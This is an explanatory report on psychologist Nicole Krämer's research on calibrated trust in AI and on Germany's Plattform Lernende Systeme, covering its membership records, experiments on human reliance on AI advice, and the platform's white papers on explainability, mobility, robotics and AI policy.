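# Nicole Krämer, Plattform Lernende Systeme and trust in AI

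## What is Plattform Lernende Systeme, and did Nicole Krämer take part in it?

Plattform Lernende Systeme ("Learning Systems Platform") is a network of about 200 experts on artificial intelligence in Germany. The federal research ministry founded it in 2017. Its members come from universities, companies, trade unions and welfare organisations. They write papers on what AI can do, what can go wrong with it and what companies and governments should do next. Trust in AI is a recurring subject.

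Nicole Krämer has been professor of social psychology, media and communication at the University of Duisburg-Essen since 2007, according to the CV in the university's *Leitung des Fachgebiets Sozialpsychologie Prof. Dr. Nicole Krämer*. Krämer studies how people deal with robots, virtual agents and social media. Krämer is one of four founding members of the Research Center Trustworthy Data Science and Security (RC Trust), according to RC Trust's *Portrait of Nicole Krämer*.

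Krämer does not appear in any of the three lists of working-group members that the platform printed in its progress reports of December 2020, late 2022 and September 2025, although that overlap would make Krämer an obvious person to recruit. Krämer could still have had a smaller role, such as giving a talk or contributing to a paper as a guest.

### Who runs the platform

*Selbstverständnis und Ziele der Plattform*, a short statement of Plattform Lernende Systeme's aims, defines *lernende Systeme* as machines, robots and software that complete a task using data, without a programmer specifying every step. In practice, the platform deals with all kinds of AI.

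The idea came from outside the ministry. Two bodies proposed it, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Künstliche Intelligenz zum Nutzen der Gesellschaft gestalten*, the progress report of 2020: a forum on autonomous systems within the Hightech-Forum, which advised the government on research policy, and acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering. acatech has stayed close to the centre ever since. Its president and the federal research minister share the chair, and the people change with the offices. Anja Karliczek and Karl-Heinz Streibich held it in 2020. Bettina Stark-Watzinger and Jan Wörner had taken over by the time of the second report, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Mit KI zu Innovation und nachhaltigem Wachstum*. The current pair, Dorothee Bär and Claudia Eckert, introduce the third, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI verantwortlich gestalten* (2025). (Eckert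 already knew the platform from the inside, as an ordinary member of its IT security subgroup in both earlier lists.)

The two chairs head a steering committee, the *Lenkungskreis*, which decides on strategy and subjects. An office at acatech in Munich, with the equivalent of seven full-time posts in 2020, coordinates the groups and deals with the press and the public. The members work unpaid, in seven working groups. These were the groups and their leaders in September 2025:

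| Working group | Subject | Leaders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Technological enablers and data science | Methods of AI, from collecting data to building key technologies | Ute Schmid, Volker Tresp |
| 2. Work, qualification and human-machine interaction | AI in the workplace, training, and the way people and technical systems divide tasks and respond to each other | Elisabeth André, Matthias Peissner |
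| 3. IT security, privacy, law and ethics | Attacks and data protection in one subgroup, legal and ethical questions in the other | Detlef Houdeau and Jörn Müller-Quade; Jessica Heesen and Frauke Rostalski |
| 4. Innovation, business models and processes | Products and services that companies build on data | Susanne Boll, Corina Apachiţe |
| 5. Mobility and intelligent transport systems | Automated traffic on land, on water and in the air | Claus Bahlmann, Tobias Hesse |
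| 6. Health, medical technology and care | Diagnosis, prevention, medical research and nursing | Klemens Budde, Karsten Hiltawsky |
| 7. Learning robotic systems | Robots that learn | Jürgen Beyerer, Elsa Kirchner |

Group 7 had a narrower brief at first. In 2020 it was called "Hostile Environments" and dealt with machines for the deep sea, space and disaster areas.

Group 2 is closest to Krämer's field and has an unusually mixed membership. In 2025 it included people from the unions IG Metall and ver.di and the trade union confederation DGB, someone from the employers' confederation BDA, staff of KUKA, BMW and Infineon, university engineers, and labour researchers. A paper on AI at work from this group has the backing of both unions and employers, so its wording is probably cautious.

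### How a paper comes about, and whose opinion it is

Each group discusses the opportunities, problems and conditions of AI in its area and turns the results into scenarios, recommendations, design options or roadmaps. The office coordinates this. Groups often work together. For example, the mobility group led *Vertrauen in KI-basierte Mobilität* (2024), a white paper on trust in AI-based transport, and members of the security, law and ethics group contributed. Anyone can download the finished papers from the platform's online library, and some are in English.

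Whether such a paper represents the views of its authors, the platform or the government depends partly on its format. The platform lists white papers under the name of one or more working groups. It lists short explainers in the series *KI Kompakt* under its own name, including one from June 2024 on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, which sets duties according to risk. A November 2020 position paper on resilience and digital sovereignty is listed under the steering committee. Of these papers, it comes closest to an official line, because a minister co-chairs that committee.

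The imprints of the 2020 and 2025 progress reports name the platform, through its office at acatech, as the publisher, not the ministry. A reference in the 2020 report shows how the platform wants a group's paper cited. It lists "Heesen, J. et al." as editors of a paper on the certification of AI systems and notes that the paper comes "from the platform". A white paper is therefore best read as the view of the experts named on it, published by the platform, rather than as a statement of government policy.

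The platform calls itself an independent broker, which slightly overstates its independence. A serving minister co-chairs it, and one of its aims, according to its English-language page *Concentrating knowledge, illustrating perspectives*, is to foster Germany's position as an international technology leader. Its papers are therefore unlikely to conclude that Germany should not pursue AI, though neither fact means that officials edit them.

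### The record on Krämer

The member lists cover all seven groups at three dates, and Krämer is in none of them. If she had been a member, she would most likely have been in group 2, which works on human-machine interaction, or in the subgroup on law and ethics, which includes philosophers, communication scholars and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. The platform's web pages for groups 1, 2, 3 and 7 did not name her in 2026 either, but they list only some members, so this is weak evidence.

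A quick search could turn up misleading near-matches. Stefan Kramer, a computer scientist in Mainz, belongs to group 1 and appears in all three lists. The headline of a University of Mainz web page, *Prof. Kramer participates in "Plattform lernende Systeme"* (2019), gives only his surname and is easy to misread. Duisburg-Essen has a prominent link to the platform through Elsa Kirchner, who has co-led the robotics group since mid-2022 and is a professor in the same engineering faculty as Krämer. An interview on chatbots and trust by Ferrarese (2023) belongs to a separate network, Plattform Privatheit, despite the similar name and subject.

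Krämer's CV does not mention Plattform Lernende Systeme. This is weak evidence that she did not take part, because the latest membership entry dates from 2008 and the publication list ends in 2018, one year after the platform began.

The three member lists show who belonged only at particular times, so they can't rule out membership at other times. The platform started work in September 2017 and the earliest list dates from December 2020, so someone who joined at the start and left after two years would not appear in any of them. Membership does change. Ulrike von Luxburg of the University of Tübingen, for example, was in group 1 in 2022 but is not in the list before or the list after. The group lists also leave out the steering committee, which the reports present separately.

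People also work with the platform without joining a group. Its 2022 report describes two debates on trust in driverless vehicles. Thomas Liebig and Daniel Neider spoke at one, and Thomas Körzdörfer and Caroline Schießl at the other. None of the four is on any group's list for that year. Krämer did not speak at either debate. The report also includes an interview on biodiversity research with Jana Wäldchen, who is not in a group either. The platform also publishes a series of short interviews on its website, called "3 Questions for ...".

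The only firm finding is that Krämer was not a member of a working group at any of the three dates. No platform paper, interview or talk by Krämer has come to light, but a member list cannot show whether a group brought in an outside psychologist for one chapter. Only the author lists of the individual papers could settle whether Krämer wrote for the platform as a guest, and an outside reviewer might not be named anywhere.

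Krämer works with people who lead the platform's groups, but in university projects that are not part of the platform. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's project pages, KIKI runs from 2025 to 2028 and studies what pre-school children need from AI. Krämer's partners include Jessica Heesen, who co-leads the platform's subgroup on law and ethics, and Ute Schmid, who co-leads group 1. The team develops materials to teach children that AI systems do not work like humans, can produce false information and can collect private data unnoticed. Heesen is also a partner in DiversPrivat, a project on privacy protection for vulnerable groups that began in 2023. The federal research ministry, which founded the platform, funds both projects. The shared colleagues and funder would explain why Krämer's name appears near the platform's.

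Krämer also joined the scientific advisory board of the IWM, a research institute in Tübingen, in early 2023 (IWM, 2023). In March 2026 the consumer protection ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia invited Krämer to an event on chatbots, according to RC Trust's *When AI advises consumers* (2026). In June 2026 Krämer worked with the German Psychological Society on human-centred AI (RC Trust, *Human-centered AI starts with human minds*, 2026).

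### Trust, trustworthiness and acceptance

Krämer and the platform's authors use the same few words, and in everyday speech these words run together.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot fully check. The idea goes back to a model of trust between people that Roger Mayer and colleagues published in 1995. In an article on generative AI, BAdW (2026), the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities explains that the user is the one who trusts and the AI system is the one trusted. The user accepts being vulnerable, expecting the system to do something that matters to them. The psychologist Markus Langer uses the same definition in the interview *Let's Talk AI with Markus Langer*, Langer and Steffen (2025), including the condition that the willingness holds whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control the other, so someone who will only use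 a system after checking every output does not trust it in this sense.

Trustworthiness refers to the properties of a system, such as reliability and security, that justify relying on it. In *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz*, Schmid lists performance and robustness, transparency and explainability, freedom from discrimination, and human control and oversight. Eckert's foreword to the 2025 progress report gives a similar list and adds the lawful handling of sensitive data. People can trust a system that has none of these properties, or not trust one that has them all. Krämer is mainly interested in how well people's trust matches a system's trustworthiness, which Krämer and Steffen (2025), in *Let's Talk AI with Nicole Krämer*, call calibrated trust.

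Acceptance is the willingness of people, or of a whole society, to use a technology or to have it used around them.

A driverless night bus shows the difference between trustworthiness, trust and acceptance. Suppose its sensors recognise pedestrians well in dry weather but badly in snow. The bus is then less trustworthy in snow, whatever its passengers think. One passenger trusts it after twenty smooth rides since spring, but that trust will be misplaced in the January snow. Another has very little trust in the bus but accepts it because there is no other way home after midnight. A neighbour trusts the bus to drive better than any human but doesn't accept it, and signs a petition against it because it puts drivers out of work.

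Just under half of the passengers in an autonomous test vehicle did not yet feel completely at ease, according to a survey by the Berlin transport company BVG that Plattform Lernende Systeme cites in the 2022 report. Feeling at ease is not quite the same as trust, but these people, like the second passenger, had already boarded. The 2024 white paper on mobility links acceptance and trust more closely, and describes acceptance by the individual and society together as the key to trust. The night bus example suggests that the link is looser, and that the number of passengers is a poor measure of how many trust the driver.

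## What does Nicole Krämer say about trust in AI?

Krämer's central claim is that people should trust an AI system as much as it deserves and no more. Increasing trust helps only when people trust a good system too little. She explains this for general readers in the interview with Barbara Steffen. Her experiments test parts of it and support some of what she says there, but in one of them trained doctors made the opposite mistake to the one that worries her most.

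### The interview

The interview belongs to a series of conversations with more than 30 AI experts, which Steffen, Lee and Steffen (2025) sum up in *Let's Talk AI*. Springer published a book version, *Let's Talk AI with Psychology Expert Nicole Krämer*, in 2026. The interview is undated, but it must have taken place between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and October 2024, because the reference list still gives a paper from that month as "accepted".

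Krämer and Steffen consider trust calibrated when it matches a system's abilities, and define explainability as the degree to which a system can communicate the basic workings of its algorithms. Explanations often serve experts who want to understand their own models better. Krämer is more interested in what lay people should know, for example that ChatGPT uses statistics to predict the most probable next word. She leaves open whether people need to understand an AI system to trust it.

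*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) credits the term "calibration" to John Lee and Katrina See, who wrote about automation in 2004. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the original problem was to help industrial operators decide when to rely on their machines. Krämer helped bring the idea into AI research, partly through a 2023 survey with Magdalena Wischnewski and Emmanuel Müller that urged researchers to focus on calibrated trust.

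Krämer says that calibrating trust in an AI system starts with establishing how reliable the system is, for instance through formal verification (a mathematical proof that software behaves as specified) or by measuring how uncertain its answers are. She calls this problem "not trivial". Psychologists can then measure how much people trust the system and compare that with its reliability. She also wants ethicists and lawyers involved.

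Trust affects whether people use a system only if they have a choice. A doctor can decide whether to consult diagnostic software, whereas users of Instagram or TikTok may not even notice how much AI those platforms use.

Krämer thinks that people trusted ChatGPT more than it deserved when it appeared, because it was so good at conversation. For this she cites an early survey by other researchers. Her explanation is that a machine that talks seems human, so people apply their social habits to it. That idea comes from experiments on how people treat computers, which go back decades. (ChatGPT surprised Krämer too. Two weeks before its release, she says, she would have told any journalist that such a system was at least 50 years away.)

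Krämer's strongest claim in the interview is that the most unethical course is to deploy systems that people trust but that are not trustworthy. Experiments can show how often this happens, but they cannot show that it is worse than letting people ignore a system that could help them.

### Too much trust and too little

A made-up example shows the effect of each mistake. Suppose a plant app correctly identifies 80 of 100 plants, and its user, working alone, correctly identifies 70. The user is right about 70% of the plants the app gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong, so their errors are independent.

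| What the user does | Errors in 100 plants |
| --- | --- |
| Never follows the app | 30 |
| Always follows the app | 20 |
| Overrules it on 10 of its 20 mistakes, and nowhere else | 13 |
| Overrules it on those 10 mistakes and on 10 correct answers | 16 |
| Overrules it on all 20 mistakes, and nowhere else | 6 |

A user who never follows the app trusts it too little and makes ten more errors than necessary. A user who always follows it makes 20 errors, 14 of which they would have avoided alone. A third user spots half of the app's mistakes, relies on their own judgement for those ten plants and gets seven right, which leaves 13 errors. Rejecting correct answers reduces this gain, and once the user rejects 24 of them, always following the app would have led to fewer errors.

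The example also shows a gap in Krämer's definition. Someone who knows that the app is right 80% of the time has perfectly calibrated trust in it, but still doesn't know whether it is right about the plant in front of them. With that knowledge alone, the best they can do is follow the app every time and accept 20 errors. To get down to 13, they also need to tell good advice from bad case by case, which researchers call appropriate reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* points out that studies tend to measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in much the same way, although they are different.

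### Dermatologists who ignored good advice

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) measured both trust and reliance. Krämer is the last of its five authors. In the summer of 2023, 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years of experience, each judged 24 images of skin lesions online. They moved a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malign", saw the verdict of a simulated AI and could then change their answer. The researchers had told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was right in 19 of the 24 cases.

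The doctors were right in about 64% of cases without the AI and 65% with it. If they had adopted its answer every time, they would have been right in 79%.

In 1,384 judgements, the doctor was initially wrong and the AI was right, but the doctor switched to the right answer in only 139 of them (10%). In another 569, the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong, and the doctor switched to the wrong answer in 82 (14%). So these doctors mostly erred by trusting the AI too little. They missed 1,245 chances to correct a mistake and followed wrong advice 82 times. They gave correct advice only very slightly more weight than incorrect advice.

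Doctors who reported more trust in the AI accepted more of its good advice and also more of its bad advice. Trust made them more compliant without making them more discerning, which supports Krämer's view that raising trust is the wrong target. The effect was small. Trust accounted for about 6% of the differences in how far doctors relied on the AI. (The article also gives a figure of 24.1% for accepting good advice, but the test statistic printed beside it implies about 6% there too.)

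In the interview, Krämer hopes that calibration will not have to depend on the individual, since that would make it hard to build into a system. But among the dermatologists, those with a general tendency to trust technology followed the AI more, while those with long experience followed it less and fell for fewer of its errors. Küper and colleagues conclude that trusting beginners need warnings about possible errors, while experienced doctors need a reason to reconsider their first answer. However, doctors with more than five years of experience gained about as little accuracy from the AI as the others did.

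The experiment probably overstates how stubborn doctors are. Any answer near the middle of the slider, from 41 to 60, counted as wrong. A doctor who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion had listened to the AI but was still marked wrong. The AI also gave no reasons, and the doctors knew nothing else about the patient. Its five errors were on random images, whether easy or hard. A real system may fail more often on unusual cases, which would give an experienced doctor a better chance of guessing when to overrule it.

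In *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance*, an earlier experiment, Küper and Krämer asked 250 lay people to assign artworks to periods. They accepted correct advice more often than the dermatologists did, but also gave way to wrong advice more often. Most of them presumably knew little about art history and had nothing at stake, so deferring to the AI was reasonable. Overtrust may well be the greater danger for the public, as Krämer fears, but it was not the main problem among the dermatologists.

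### Do explanations and humanlike design help?

Designers often propose explanations to calibrate trust, and many also make systems more humanlike. The objection to both is that they may only make people more trusting. That would be a problem because, as the dermatologists show, a user who trusts more also accepts more bad advice.

Krämer's own evidence on explanations is about understanding. In *Let Me Explain What I Did or What I Would Have Done* (2024), Szczuka, Krämer and four co-authors assigned 762 people to different versions of an AI system. Some read why the system had reached its result, others read why it had not reached a different one, and a comparison group got no explanation. Explanations improved understanding, and people grasped the facts better with the "why not" kind, even though they found it more complex.

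Understanding a system better should help people judge its overall quality, but it won't necessarily help them spot its errors. Küper and colleagues cite mixed results from medicine. In one study, medical students learned from explanations which features to look at and performed better. In another, clinicians were more accurate with the AI, but adding explanations didn't improve their accuracy further. Explanations that teach people what to check therefore look more promising than ones that merely reassure them. But the objection still stands, because neither of Krämer's experiments tests whether an explanation helps people reject wrong answers.

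The case for humanlike design is weaker still, because a friendlier manner can raise trust without making the system more accurate. In *Tricking into Trusting?*, Krämer, Lamia and colleagues (2025) tested two humanlike features of ChatGPT, typing behaviour and addressing the user personally, on 617 people. Each person saw one of the four combinations of these features. They measured trust in ChatGPT's ability, integrity and benevolence, which is roughly the belief that the other party means well. Typing behaviour raised trust only in ChatGPT's benevolence. People who felt that ChatGPT was similar to them trusted it more, but that feeling did not explain the effect of the typing.

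This slightly supports Krämer's worry, since the way a program's text appeared made people think better of its intentions. But the experiment measured what people reported, not whether they then followed wrong answers.

Other experiments found less evidence that humanlike design increases trust. In the 2024 study of explanations, half of the versions with explanations referred to themselves and half used neutral wording, which made no difference to trust or understanding. Krämer, Kühn and Horstmann (2025), in *My AI is not My (Virtual) Friend*, also report humanlike chatbot features that do not foster trust. Outside Krämer's group, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) compared users across several countries. Participants rated their trust in the AI and played a game for money. Each player chose how many of 100 points to send to the AI. The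 points sent tripled in value, and the AI decided how many to give back. Humanlike design made the AI seem more human, but its effect on trust varied between countries.

These results weaken the claim that humanlike features reliably create trust. Krämer's broader point about ChatGPT remains largely untested, because the two experiments, with 617 and 762 people, compared versions that all used ordinary language. If fluent language alone makes people treat a machine as a person, a typing effect or the word "I" would add little.

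### Regulation

Krämer's clearest public statement on regulation is her remark in the interview that "we probably need regulation", though she does not say what the rules should contain. She doubts that anything except money motivates companies, and asks who would pay to make a system more trustworthy or more honest about its limits. This is a judgement about business, which is outside her research. It is more convincing for free chatbots than for medical software, which a hospital can test before paying for it.

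One common proposal is a seal showing users that an AI system has passed a check. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study of such seals. The seals generally made no difference to people's trust, but they did increase trust in the AI among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, although they understood this kind the least. A seal may therefore calibrate trust only if the institution people trust also tests systems well.

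According to RC Trust's announcement of the ministry's chatbot event in March 2026, Krämer stresses the risks that people overestimate what AI can do and form one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots. Krämer's panel was also due to discuss whether European AI rules and consumer law are sufficient, but the announcement does not give Krämer's answer.

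## What do the platform's papers say about trust, human-machine interaction and acceptance?

Four of the platform's white papers deal with how people and AI systems should work together. They give much the same advice, which is to let people try a system early, leave them some control over it and explain as much as they can use. Most of this advice is expert judgement. The papers are less consistent than Krämer about whether the aim is for people to trust AI more or for their trust to match what a system can do.

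Krämer is not an author of the papers on mobility (2024) or robotics (2025), and neither paper cites her work, even where it agrees with her.

### Dividing work between people and machines

The oldest of the four is *Criteria for Human-Machine Interaction with AI*, which the platform's group on work and human-machine interaction published on 25 June 2020. Its lead author is Norbert Huchler, a sociologist of work at the Institute for Social Science Research in Munich. When software can do part of a job, someone has to decide again which part people keep, and the group wants people and software to complement each other. AI systems "neither have to replace employees nor compete with them", Huchler says in acatech's *Criteria for AI in the company*. The criteria are meant for the people who plan, develop and introduce such systems.

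The criteria form four clusters: protection of the individual, trustworthiness, a sensible division of labour and favourable working conditions. An invented example shows what each could mean in practice. An insurer gives its claims handlers software that reads every claim and recommends paying, refusing or investigating it.

Protection of the individual would cover the data that the software collects about the handlers themselves. The software records when each handler opens and closes a claim, and a manager could easily use those times to rank the handlers. The insurer should decide before the launch who may see the times and for what purpose.

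Trustworthiness would concern the recommendations. A handler who reads "refuse" needs to know which documents led to that result, how often such recommendations are wrong, and who is responsible for a wrongful refusal. Without this information, careful handlers will check everything again and the software will save no time.

It might be sensible to leave claims for stolen bicycles and broken windows to the software, and to give handlers the claims that require judging a customer's story. The handlers would also need the power to overrule the software.

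On working conditions, a press summary from the science news service idw says that people must remain able to act. AI should not take over the parts of a job that motivate people, teach them something or are good for their health, and it should not get in the way of worthwhile contact with colleagues. In the insurance office, these requirements clash with the division of labour just described. If the software settles every simple claim, trainees lose the cases they would have learned on, and experienced handlers spend all day on disputes. The insurer may have to leave some easy claims to people even though the software is faster, which costs money and is probably where a union and an employer would start to disagree.

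The criteria appear to be based on expert judgement, shaped by negotiation. Huchler (2021), in *Vorstellung des Whitepapers „Kompetenzen für KI“ der Plattform Lernende Systeme (BMBF)*, describes a later platform paper on AI skills as a compromise between many parties, and counts the 2020 criteria among the rounds of agreement that led to it. This makes the criteria useful to an employer and a works council looking for common ground, but it is not evidence that employees trust a system more, or work better with it, if it meets the criteria.

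### Why passengers need experience

In the 2024 paper on mobility from Plattform Lernende Systeme, Claus Bahlmann, Rudolf Felix, Axel Hahn and 12 co-authors worry that without trust, people will reject AI-based transport and politicians will restrict it. Making vehicles safe is not enough, in their view, because trust is subjective and depends on safety only indirectly. Even if engineers could prove mathematically that a vehicle was trustworthy, some people would still not trust it.

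According to the paper, passengers come to trust a vehicle that keeps doing what they expect and pursues goals they share, such as a shorter or safer journey. A lane-keeping assistant that steers earlier than expected may startle the driver into steering against it, which makes an accident more likely and reduces the driver's trust. Expectations also differ between passengers. Some are reassured by a calm driving style while others prefer a sporty one, so no single setting will suit everybody. The paper therefore links trust to user involvement as well as experience. Developers will not find out what people want from the vehicle if they test it only under artificial conditions.

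Some of these expectations are moral, such as whether a driverless bus should wait for someone running towards the stop when the passengers on board want to leave on time. A human driver decides by feel, considering the time of day, the slack in the timetable and whether the latecomer has difficulty walking. Bahlmann and colleagues expect such decisions to influence trust strongly, and consider them far more relevant than the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway train.

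The papers advise companies to begin with uses whose benefit is certain, even if it is small. Their examples include automated driving in limited settings, such as motorways at up to 60 km/h, large car parks and passenger shuttles at airports. Users should be able to adjust and correct a system, and it should learn from the corrections as long as it stays safe and legal. Companies should say what data they collect and why, without overwhelming people with detail, and should not advertise abilities that the system lacks.

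The authors rely on published studies and their own judgement, and collected no new data. One of the studies, at the French carmaker PSA, found that passengers in a supposedly fully automated car came to trust and accept it. The researchers had a person secretly control the car, a technique known as the "Wizard of Oz" method. The study supports the claim that experience builds trust, but because the passengers came to trust automation that did not exist, it also shows that such trust can be unrelated to the quality of the system.

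Smooth rides are weak evidence that a driverless bus is safe. If the bus makes a dangerous mistake on one ride in 50, a passenger still has about a two-in-three chance of 20 faultless rides in a row (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). By then, most passengers would feel they had tested the bus thoroughly.

Bahlmann and colleagues see part of this problem. They warn against blind trust and describe a loop in which people who rely on automation lose their own skills, use the automation more and so trust it more. They cite aviation, where the US authorities estimated that pilots use automation for 90% of flight time and feared that pilots were becoming dependent on it. But if losing a skill can increase trust, growing trust is a poor measure of success. This is Krämer's argument for calibrated trust, and Bahlmann and colleagues make only part of it.

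One of their suggestions does separate the two questions. A developer could treat an AI system like a learner driver, testing it in a wide range of situations and approving it only for those it has passed. Explanations would matter mainly after a mistake, when engineers need to find out what went wrong, so the system would not have to provide them all the time.

### Who needs an explanation of a refused loan?

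*Nachvollziehbare KI* ("traceable AI", meaning AI whose results people can follow) is a 2025 white paper on explanations from the group on technological enablers and data science. Wojciech Samek, Ute Schmid and their co-authors note that even experts often cannot see how a complex system reaches its results, but they do not conclude that every system must explain itself. They give the example of blind people, who rely on guide dogs without knowing how the dog recognises a zebra crossing, because they can rely on the trainer.

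Before building an explanation, developers should therefore ask who needs it, what it should explain, how and for what purpose. The paper illustrates this with seven fictional people. One of them, Tobias, is an average citizen who has played with ChatGPT and never cared how it works. When he applies for a loan, the bank's AI system rates the risk of default as too high, the bank refuses, and he wants to know why.

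The bank gives him a counterfactual, a statement of what would have had to be different for him to get the loan. To use invented figures, the bank might tell him that the system would have approved his application if he had owed €6,000 instead of €9,000. He now knows what he can work on. He can also check whether the bank used the right data, and object if he never owed €9,000.

Other people around the same system need something else. Applied to the bank, the authors' descriptions of different users give roughly this picture:

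| Who | What | How | What for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tobias | The decision on his application | A short counterfactual | Checking his data and improving his chances |
| A loan adviser | The recommendation for one customer | A simple display that is quick to read | Questioning the recommendation under time pressure |
| The developer | The training data, the model and its results | Several technical methods side by side | Finding and correcting errors |
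| An outside auditor | The data, the model and its results | Measurements that fit the auditor's checklist | Judging whether the system meets the standard |

Krämer's research partly supports choosing a counterfactual for Tobias, since counterfactuals are closely related to the "why not" explanations that worked best in her 2024 experiment with Szczuka. But participants found the "why not" explanations more complex, whereas Samek and Schmid say that lay people usually understand counterfactuals easily.

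A clear explanation can still mislead, because many methods infer it only from the model's inputs and outputs, and it may not match what the model does. If the real threshold was €4,000, Tobias could pay off €3,000 and the bank would refuse him again. Asking a chatbot to explain its own answer doesn't solve this, because the explanation can be as wrong as the answer. Samek and Schmid also point out that models often pick up correlations rather than causes, so Tobias might change something that improves his score without making him better able to repay the loan. A list of decisive factors also doesn't tell him whether the bank should be using them. For people who have to act on a decision, Samek and Schmid want explanations that also cover why the process is legally and ethically defensible.

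They first advise companies to consider whether a simpler model would do. A bank that scores applicants with a short formula has much less to explain. Companies that do need a complex model should fit explanations to their users and add information on traceability to the model's documentation. They also recommend explainable AI as a way to stand out from competitors, citing a McKinsey study which found that companies that build digital trust are more likely to raise their profits significantly. That finding does not show that explanations caused the profits, since well-run firms may be better at both explaining their AI and making money.

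The paper reviews research and illustrates it with fictional cases. The description of Tobias draws on a survey in which about half the population rated their knowledge of AI in the middle of a five-point scale. His satisfaction with the explanation is the authors' assumption.

### Robots and chatbots as partners

Unlike Tobias, who never has to meet the system that turned him down, a care home resident has direct contact with the robot that lifts them out of bed. *KI in der Robotik* (March 2025), which Beyerer and Kirchner wrote with 17 co-authors for the platform's group on learning robotic systems, discusses robots that learn from the people around them. A worker might steer the robot by remote control at first, then approve its suggestions, and later step in only when its confidence is low.

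Such a robot cannot learn unless people help it. The authors worry that workers will be reluctant to help because they fear for their jobs, safety or privacy, especially if they are poorly informed. Employers should therefore involve future users in pilot projects, train them, provide places to try the robots out and plan for safety from the start. The authors also refer employers to the four clusters of 2020. Staff should be able to rate what a robot has learned, and the robot must be reliable enough that they do not spend their time correcting it.

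The platform's papers recommend involving a wide range of people, including unions, safety inspectors, people in need of care and their relatives. For uses of AI that divide the public, they suggest citizens' assemblies to discuss what is ethically acceptable and how much people should still decide for themselves. They treat acceptance here as something society might have good reasons to refuse.

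Beyerer and Kirchner also write about managers' trust, by which they mostly mean confidence that a robot will work and pay for itself. This is quite different from the trust of the care home's residents, who carry the physical risk and probably had no say in the purchase, so a project can convince managers and still fail residents.

The paper draws on literature and on seven uses of robots, from farming to space travel, which teams described under the same headings and the group then compared. Some of these uses lie well in the future, so the cases show what experts expect and cannot show whether people came to trust the robots. The main data on acceptance come from a 2021 survey by Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel, in which representatives of German industry named feeling informed, not fearing for one's job and trusting the robot among the important conditions for introducing one successfully.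 The people who work next to the robots might have answered differently. The paper's discussion of trust is also almost entirely about how to gain it. There is little about trusting a robot too much, although a nurse who did so could make a mistake that injures someone.

Treating a machine as a partner has risks. Eva Bittner, a platform member and professor of socio-technical system design at Universität Hamburg, studies how chatbots and assistants change work. In a 2023 interview in the platform's *3 Questions for* series, she says that "people tend to perceive IT systems as social actors". Her remark closely resembles Krämer's explanation of why people trusted ChatGPT so readily.

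People may reveal private or company information because a system is convenient and saves them time, according to a text on working with AI that idw distributed. The text recommends making systems trustworthy and transparent, and training people to use them critically. It also calls for research into how teams of people and machines differ from human teams and from the use of ordinary software. That difference matters for the robotics paper's advice to build trust by working together, because some of that trust may come from social habit and have little to do with how well the machine performs.

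### Does more transparency bring more trust?

The papers from 2024 and 2025 share the assumption that people who know more about a system will trust and accept it more. Bahlmann and colleagues write that the better people can follow what an AI product does, the more they will trust it. Samek and Schmid expect a lack of transparency to reduce trust, and Beyerer and Kirchner blame fear of robots partly on poor information.

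Bahlmann and colleagues think that showing passengers all the available information would unsettle them. Samek and Schmid write that the link between explanations and trust is not clear-cut, and that an explanation people do not immediately understand can make them distrust a system without good reason.

Research by others is inconclusive. Bahlmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Farke and colleagues of Google's My Activity page, which shows users the data Google has stored about them. They conclude from it that people agree more readily to share data when they can see the reason and the benefit. This supports openness about data, but someone can know what data a car records without knowing why it braked. Evidence on explanations of decisions is less encouraging. The medical results that Küper and colleagues cite are mixed, and they concern accuracy rather than trust. Bahlmann and colleagues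 concede that few studies have examined whether explainable models achieve their aims, such as helping people notice a mistake.

Explanations also should not always increase trust. Suppose one bank's system judges applicants by their income and debts, and another's relies heavily on their postcode. Honest explanations should increase trust in the first system and reduce it in the second. If they raised trust in both, they would be persuading people regardless of how good the system was. Samek and Schmid seem to accept this when they write about calibrating trust and justified distrust. Yet they also name strengthening trust in AI as a general aim of explainability, and a bank with a bad system cannot honestly do both.

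It is even harder to win acceptance by informing people. A worker who teaches a robot a task well is meant to have less and less to do with it. If the employer intends to cut jobs, transparency requires telling the workers, who would then have good reason to stop teaching the robot. The industry survey lists both feeling informed and not fearing for one's job among the conditions for success, but an employer can offer both only if the jobs are safe.

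## What do the platform's papers ask of German and European AI policy?

In three papers from 2020 and 2021, the platform advises governments to leave most AI systems alone, have the risky ones checked before use, and give people a way to object to unfair results. The EU's AI Act, passed later, follows a similar plan but more often lets companies check their own systems. Krämer is not an author of any of the three papers, one of which lists four guest authors.

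The Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems and leaves most others largely free. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed them until 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as hiring and lending, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

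### A right to object

*Ethik-Briefing*, a guide that Heesen wrote with Armin Grunwald, Tobias Matzner and Alexander Roßnagel in October 2020, names a lack of trust as a main reason why people do not accept AI. It cites a survey in which almost 60% of respondents said they would turn down a smart home with AI, partly because they feared losing their autonomy. People with that fear may trust the technology and still not accept it, so an off switch would help them more than a safety certificate.

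One of the guide's examples is hiring software that marks women down because it learned from ten years of successful applicants, most of whom were men. The guide suggests that policymakers set non-discrimination standards that auditors can test such software against, and give the people affected a way to object. The guide calls these measures options, while acatech's *Develop and apply AI responsibly* (2020) presents them as recommendations.

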